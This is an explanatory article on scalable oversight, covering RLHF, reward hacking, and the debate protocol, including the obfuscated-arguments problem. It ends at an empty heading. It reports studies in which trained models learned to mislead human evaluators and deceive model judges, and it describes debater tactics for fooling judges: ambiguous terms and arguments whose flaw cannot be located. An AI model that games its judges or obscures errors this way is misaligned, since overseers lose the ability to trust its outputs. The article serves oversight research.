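# Debate and process supervision as oversight methods for training language models

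## Before 2018: why feedback on final outputs can mislead training

Debate and process supervision are two methods of supervising language models. Both address a weakness in training, in which developers reward the outputs that a judge, either a person or another model, rates highly. If the judge cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training encourages both. In debate, a second model attacks the first model's answer before the judge decides. In process supervision, the judge assesses the steps of the work rather than only its result. Researchers had described the weakness by 2017, mostly with robots and video game players in mind, and both methods took shape from 2018 onwards.

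### How feedback becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system called a policy produces an output and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how good a summary is or how tidy a room is.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to compare. Their overseers watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game player, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices. Such a network is a reward model. If $\hat r(1)$ and $\hat r(2)$ are the total scores it gives to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

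$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(1)}}{e^{\hat r(1)} + e^{\hat r(2)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. The policy trained against the network's score while people continued to make new comparisons, and they had to judge less than 1% of the policy's behavior.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors first wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from every pair in the ranking. Finally, reinforcement learning raised the average of

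$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitating model it started from. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were at the start. Its average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The results were good: labelers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning a target on which careful people often differ.

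Human comparisons are expensive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human comparisons about harmfulness with a model's judgments. They showed a model two answers to a harmful prompt and asked which better satisfied a written principle, drawn from a list of roughly ten. They trained a reward model on these judgments and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant as before. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels, though the researchers warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

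The third variant uses no learned judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this kind of training. A fixed program checks the answer and gives a constant reward if it is right and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, database facts and games as suitable domains. An answer can still pass the check without being correct, as when a program exploits incomplete test cases. Research plans and policy advice have no answer key, so for these the developer needs a judge again.

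### Reward hacking and best-of-N

Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of through better work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can shut off its camera. If the designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The second case is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

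OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers could see what had gone wrong, so they were able to fix the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. The theorem shows that some policy change would raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one, but whether and how soon training finds such a change is an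 empirical question.

The simplest way to study that matter is best-of-N: sample N answers from a model and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. Nothing in the model changes, yet a larger N presses harder on the scorer's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the truth and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then optimised answers against the small models and watched the large one's score. It rose and then fell. For best-of-N the curve was

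$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the penalty weight above) measures the damage from over-optimising. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. True quality rose and fell in a similar way under reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score attainable at a given distance, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

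More feedback data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality from M comparisons cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. Because M enters through the square root of a logarithm, doubling the gain that the data can support means raising M to roughly its fourth power. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth fitted the law closely. The model also assumes that comparisons track true quality up to random noise. A judge whose mistakes lean in one direction is a worse case.

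### A judge that stopped measuring correctness

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The open model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without an answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

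The arithmetic shows where the rise came from. With accuracy $a$, and with $t$ and $f$ as the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since 20.9% of answers were right, the overall pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Accuracy did not change during training, and the judge already accepted nearly all right answers, so the pass rate must have risen because the judge accepted more wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted reached 90.6% even in the most conservative of three runs. When Zhou rewarded the same model for matching the true answers, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not change, which indicates that the judge's reward caused the rise, not the training algorithm. Using a panel of three judges from different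 model families, all of whom had to accept an answer, helped little, as the panel still passed 55% of wrong answers.

The size of the gap depends partly on accuracy, which Zhou deliberately kept low by making the model answer in a bare format that suppressed its reasoning. When models could write out a chain of thought, accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap shrank to between 0.09 and 0.13. The gap can never exceed $1-a$, so it is small for a policy that is usually right. It can be larger for policies at the edge of their ability, which is also where developers most want training to help.

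Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when it was only told to recompute the problem. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks that involved no training, a smaller model used its own verdicts to pick the best of 16 candidate programs. The gap between its verdicts and the programs' actual correctness grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed. Making this judge write its own solution first widened the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong.

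### Scalable oversight and the ease of checking

Scalable oversight now refers to ways of supervising models on work that the supervisor could not judge reliably unaided. Amodei and colleagues used the term for cases where thorough evaluation takes too much time. Ideally, a user would inspect the office for hours and then report how happy they were with it, but there is only time to ask whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from time to the supervisor's ability, and to keeping supervision reliable after models match or surpass people.

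They also tested a way to study this before such models exist, taken from an earlier proposal called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts, let the participants use the model, and use expert knowledge only to grade the outcome. On exam questions and timed reading questions, people chatting with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The test was lenient because nobody had trained the assistant to win the participants' approval.

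Debate and process supervision both rest on the premise that checking work can be easier than producing it. This was true when OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Its staff then spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a clumsier flip. Checking was easy because anyone can recognise a backflip and a clip shows everything that matters about it.

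It is more doubtful that people can reliably check answers to reading comprehension questions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to read a model's argument and decide whether its answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) was right. After RLHF against a reward model for this task, people approved the answers more often, but correctness hardly improved. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and people had no time to read the text that showed the answer was wrong. On programming problems, where evaluators had ten minutes each and could run tests, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Longer limits would surely have helped, but as Wen and colleagues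 point out, the human ratings that developers collect usually come from people short of time.

### Two ways to bring the fault into view

Debate adds an opponent who is rewarded for defeating a wrong answer. This critic has a reason to find the one sentence in the passage that contradicts the answer, and a judge with three minutes has time to read one sentence. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sketched a similar idea, in which the reward function is itself an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a human would not. They added that this agent would have to be stronger, in some sense, than the agent it checks. The 2018 debate game instead sets equals against each other, in the hope that a true objection is easier to defend than a false one. The risk is that a debater on the wrong side has a strong incentive to mislead the judge.

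In process supervision, the judge evaluates a model's work step by step, without an opposing debater. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so a proof that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel earns full reward, while a proof with a single slip near the end earns none. A judge who checks each line can reward the sound ones and mark the faulty one. Substantial work on reward models that score steps began between 2021 and 2023. The method works only if each step is small enough to check, the mistake is visible in some step when read alone, and the written steps are the ones that actually produced the answer.

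### Using a method in training and using it on a question

Debate and process supervision can both be used without training the model. A user asks a question, two models argue or a scorer grades the steps, and the user takes the verdict. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, and repeated updates push the model towards whatever the judge accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. Best-of-N falls between these two uses because it leaves the model unchanged but still selects for the judge's errors. By the formula above, choosing among 16 answers moves the distribution by only about 1.8 units of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning can move it much further.

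A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence about its value as a reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a large one. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly agreed with the large judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained on the direct scorer earned almost full marks from it while their scores from the large judge collapsed. Policies trained on the reasoning judge kept improving on the large judge's scores as well. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of these policies had learned to deceive the large judge instead of doing what users asked. The same tricks won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing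 benchmark that used a different model as judge.

Bowman and colleagues noted that prompting a model to argue both sides only approximates debate, because the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the sides against each other. Models not trained to win may be poor critics, so an experiment with prompted debaters can underestimate how well debate works. They may also be poor deceivers, in which case the same experiment overestimates the judge's accuracy, since training pushes debaters to exploit the judge's errors only when its verdicts determine the reward.

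## 2018: debate is proposed as a training game

In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), they wanted a way to reward models on questions whose answers a person could neither produce nor check unaided. Christiano was already working on amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving recalled imagining a model that explains answers, another that explains the explanations, and so on without end. The Go program AlphaGo suggested having each new model look for flaws in the previous one's output instead. This turned the process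 into a two-player contest, which machine learning had become very good at.

### The rules

In its simplest form the game has two debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, and one judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
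5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody knows how to define honesty in the reward, so the debaters could collude by telling consistent lies.

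Training works by self-play. One network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched and gives the network a harder opponent as it gets better at finding flaws. As in RLHF, a reward model trained on people's verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer. The hope is that training against opponents that expose bad answers will teach the model to open with good ones.

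The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. Training still has to reach that equilibrium and stay there. The paper describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying.

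### One path through a tree of arguments

The paper's example is deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins and the judge chooses Bali. The judge has changed sides twice because of facts they might never have thought of alone.

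The exchange leaves out the beaches, the cost and the jet lag. Every statement allows many replies, so the possible debates form a tree. With ten plausible replies at each of six turns, the tree has a million paths, and the judge sees only one. That path is evidence about the others because the debaters chose it. Alice attacked Bali where she thought it was weakest, so if that attack failed, her other attacks would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a Go move can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end.

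To keep the debate on a single path, the rules have to be stricter than those of ordinary conversation. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was enough to beat her first answer. A debater also wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, however many there were. Judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, the judge may be tempted to side with him even after Alice exposes the misleading one.

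Judging the whole tree from one path also requires debaters who can find the best reply. Irving's example in the interview was the claim that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. A debater who could locate it would win at once. If neither debater can, the false claim goes unrefuted, and the judge sees the same transcript as they would if it were true.

### What a judge can settle with one advocate and with two

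Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The problems that such algorithms can solve alone make up the class P.

With one advocate, the judge can settle more questions. A large Sudoku grid is hard to fill in but easy to check, so Alice can supply a completed grid for $H$ to check. The question is now whether some evidence $x$ makes the judge accept the claim $q$, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Such problems make up the class NP. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles this case, as with the backflip that people could recognise but not perform.

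Some claims have no short piece of evidence that settles them. No single list of moves proves that White can force a win in a board game, because Black might reply differently. An opponent fills the gap. With Bob choosing a reply $y$, the question becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$: is there a statement $x$ that the judge will still accept whatever Bob says? Longer debates add further alternations of "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$). A small case has three variables, each either 0 or 1:

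$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \exists z:\quad (x = 1 \ \text{or}\ y = 1)\ \text{and}\ (y \neq z)$$

Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses $x$ and $z$, while Bob chooses $y$. She sets $x = 1$, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does. Bob picks a value for $y$, and Alice gives $z$ the other value. The judge puts in the three values and sees that both brackets hold. If the last symbol were $\forall$, the formula would be false, and Bob would choose $z$ as well, copy the value of $y$ and win. In both versions the side that is right can always win. With 100 variables there are more than $10^{30}$ combinations, but the judge of one game only has to check a single list of 100 values.

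Formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. The paper's theorem is therefore that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

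Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob challenges her, and she has to say how many lie in each half. She gives the correct four for 1 to 8, so she must claim three for 9 to 16, where there are two. Bob picks that half and she splits it again. She places the extra prime in 13 to 16, then in 15 to 16, and finally says it is 15. The judge only has to notice that 15 is three times five. Narrowing the dispute to a single number takes four splits for 16 numbers and about 30 for a billion.

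The judge does not even have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a debate in which Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge looks up only that gate and its inputs. For a computation with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

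### What the theorem assumes

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To challenge Alice in the prime game, Bob has to know how many primes each range contains, which is impractical to compute for ranges of very large numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can sometimes construct an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Researchers identified this failure soon after debate was proposed.

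The theorem also assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theoretical reason to expect self-play to converge to it. The theorem allows a different judge for each problem and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, whereas a developer has to use available people, who make mistakes and are not designed for the problem. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". The results show that a weak judge's verdict could in principle be enough to supervise much stronger systems, but they leave open whether a human judge's verdict would be enough.

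### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. After training on randomly chosen nonzero pixels (parts of the pen stroke), it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

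Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other, the liar, for a false one, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any succeeded. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

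| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names no digit | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but the middle column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. By that measure debate added 11.5 and 15 percentage points. The additional gain from making the liar commit fits the argument about single paths, since a liar who can't change stories has fewer ways to avoid being refuted. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), suggested that an image is likelier to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the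 rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment did not test most of the proposal. The debaters were untrained and chose each pixel with a search program that ran 10,000 trial continuations per move and could consult the judge throughout, which leaves open whether debaters trained by self-play would find good strategies or stay honest. Every pixel was a true fact that the judge could see directly, whereas a statement in a real debate may be false, ambiguous or beyond the judge's understanding. The debates included no arguments about arguments, which are the reason to expect debate to work on hard questions. The judge was a network with no prior opinions about the answer.

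The researchers also built a website on which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. The honest side usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were wary of drawing strong conclusions from these results, because a judge can undermine the game by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for an honest player and hard for a human liar, but it might not be hard for a lying machine.

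### Doubts about human judges

Irving and colleagues discussed at length why debate might fail, and several of their reasons concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects.

Judges may also be unable to follow the debate. The paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debaters narrow the disagreement to one inference about objects the judge can't define. In principle, a judge who knows basic mathematics can still check whether the conclusion follows from premises that both sides accept. The researchers expected readers to remain uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement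 that looks logical but is not.

Some honest answers don't reduce to a single disputed point. A good judgment may weigh many pieces of weak evidence, or depend on concepts that nobody can explain to the judge in a short exchange. Even settling the average height of everyone on Earth would take about 33 rounds of halving the population. The paper suggests that debaters should be able to win by admitting ignorance if they can defend the claim that the question is too hard, because an honest "we can't tell" does little harm, while a successful lie could be disastrous.

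Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. It could help a biased judge who is willing to reconsider reach better verdicts, but lead a judge who welcomes flattering falsehoods further astray. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people are above it. In one of their informal trials, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson who was present chose the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Letting a judge ask questions dealt with that problem in a second trial, but Irving said in the interview that telling debaters more about the judge may also show them how to exploit the judge's biases.

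Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda by a group at DeepMind, raised similar questions about whether lying stays harder than telling the truth once statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Researchers began testing debate with people and language models in 2022.

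### Multi-agent debate is a different method

Since 2023, many papers have used "debate" to mean improving answers by discussion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree. The copies cooperate, no weaker judge chooses between them, and they are not trained to win. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote. On grade-school word problems it was 85%, compared with 77% for a single copy and 81% for a majority vote.

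Later comparisons favoured voting over discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 62.0% for one copy, 69.9% for the best form of discussion and 72.4% for a vote without discussion. They reasoned that if each copy is right with probability 0.6, then on average 60% of the answers a copy reads are right, so treating them as evidence leaves its expected belief in the right answer at 0.6. Voting helps because even a small lead for the right answer becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

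The explanation assumes that the copies are alike and give every answer equal weight. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which discussion beats the vote. Both the explanation and the theorem concern models of similar ability pooling their answers. The judge in the 2018 game is weaker than the debaters, so the success or failure of discussion among similar models does not show whether such a judge can catch a lie.

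## 2019 to 2023: arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training a model that knows more than its judges to hiring a physicist as a layperson and paying according to how good the answers look. Rules that made honest answers earn the physicist more might also work for training the model. If nobody can find such rules for human experts, training the model will probably be difficult too.

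Two debaters who knew physics argued before judges who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. It chose questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why.

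In the first debates, people exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

The 2018 argument for debate relies on the honest debater being able to steer the exchange to the weakest point in the other side's case. In free conversation, honest debaters often couldn't do this. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

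The team therefore gave the debates a structure. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. A debater could concede or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. By then the dispute was supposed to be narrow enough for a judge to settle.

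Dishonest debaters then started using ambiguous terms. One argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so water spills over the edge of the tub. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater could say "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does sink lower. If the honest debater denied that water spills over, it could mean the ice and the air together. Each step was true under one reading, but no single reading made the whole argument work. The honest debater had to explain this in 250 characters to a judge who already found displacement confusing.

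The team responded by adding cross-examination. The rules save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater attacks the step about spilling if the copy answers "the ice alone", or the step about displacement if it answers "the ice and the air". If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Language models are easy to copy, but people can't be copied, so for human debaters the team either rewound the debate after a surprising answer or proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answer instead.

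In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Like the 2018 result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The team added more rules in 2020. Some dishonest arguments consisted of true claims that were misleading together, so the team let debaters contest whether the claims supported the conclusion. Some debaters kept returning to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Probabilities needed their own scoring rule. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar says 99.99%, a judge who rewards the more confident debater when the claim turns out true will favour the liar 98 times in 100. Under the team's rule, overconfidence earns slightly more in those 98 cases and loses heavily in the other two.

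In August 2020, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the team invited outsiders to attack the rules and offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour. They also screened judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The experiments are good evidence that particular tricks work on people, but because the team published no win rates, they are much weaker evidence that the final rules stop those tricks.

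### The obfuscated arguments problem

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes found a case where the honest debater did not know this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side argued that, without friction, jets that reached different distances would make a perpetual motion machine possible. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

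In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described obfuscated arguments as a general obstacle to debate. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but neither knows which. Irving and others had already pointed out that finding the best move in a debate could be computationally infeasible. Barnes and Christiano found that people could often construct obfuscated arguments deliberately, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest ones.

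The standard illustration uses prime numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Take a number that is the product of two huge secret primes. A quick procedure called the Miller-Rabin test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Both debaters can run the test.
2. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. As support, they divide all the possible factors up to its square root into, say, 1,000 ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor.
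3. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, because a product of two different primes has only one factor, apart from 1, below its square root.
4. The honest debater has to choose a range to contest. Knowing which range to choose, round after round, would amount to factoring the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that.
5. The honest debater therefore guesses, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right range. Even after a lucky guess, the dishonest debater can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones.

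The honest debater does not know where the factor is, so nearly every such debate ends with them contesting a true statement. The dishonest debater does not need to know where it is either.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that failing to find an error in the factoring argument means little, because factoring is hard, while failing to find one in the proof behind the quick test means a lot, because that proof is easy to check. They worried more about a method that works on almost any subject. The liar picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

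Logic shows how this hides an error. Let $F$ be the false conclusion and $A$ a claim that is as likely to be true as false. The liar asserts

$$(1)\ A \qquad\qquad (2)\ A \Rightarrow F$$

The second statement, "A implies F", is false only if $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of the two statements is false, and which one depends on $A$. To defend either statement, call it $P$, the liar picks another uncertain claim $B$ and asserts

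$$B \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P$$

If $P$ is true, both of these are true. If $P$ is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on $B$. Each round doubles the number of statements but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and an honest debater who can't settle $A$, $B$ and the rest can do no better than pick a statement at random.

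Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were using. But they had not systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than their writers thought.

### Why the judge can't simply reject long arguments

A rule that the debater with the long, fragile argument loses could penalize honest debaters, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. An expert may see an answer at once, using concepts that took years to learn, but has to replace those concepts with many small steps for a layperson. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out an honest argument about one of the physics puzzles, they had about 30 claims before it was half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims. If 100 independent steps each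 have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%.

Honest and obfuscated arguments look much the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater presents a complicated argument and says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, while the other says it must contain one but can't point to it. If an obfuscated argument has one error among 1,000 steps, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99% of the time and see only correct steps, as in an honest argument. A judge who trusts any argument that survives a few checks will therefore be fooled by obfuscated ones, but rejecting all such arguments would punish honest experts.

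Asking the debaters how they reached their conclusions does not help much, since an honest expert's explanation may also differ from their original reasoning. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. According to a reply in the discussion, the honest debater's suspicion might be hard to defend there, because it may rest on a feeling, developed over many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another is clean.

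Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to expose its flaws. This is possible if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would be false only if the argument contained many errors. Debaters who run in polynomial time can therefore establish only claims in the complexity class MA, which have proofs of reasonable length that a checker using some randomness can verify. They observed that a simpler method would work for such claims, in which both debaters write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker reads every line.

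### Doubly-efficient debate

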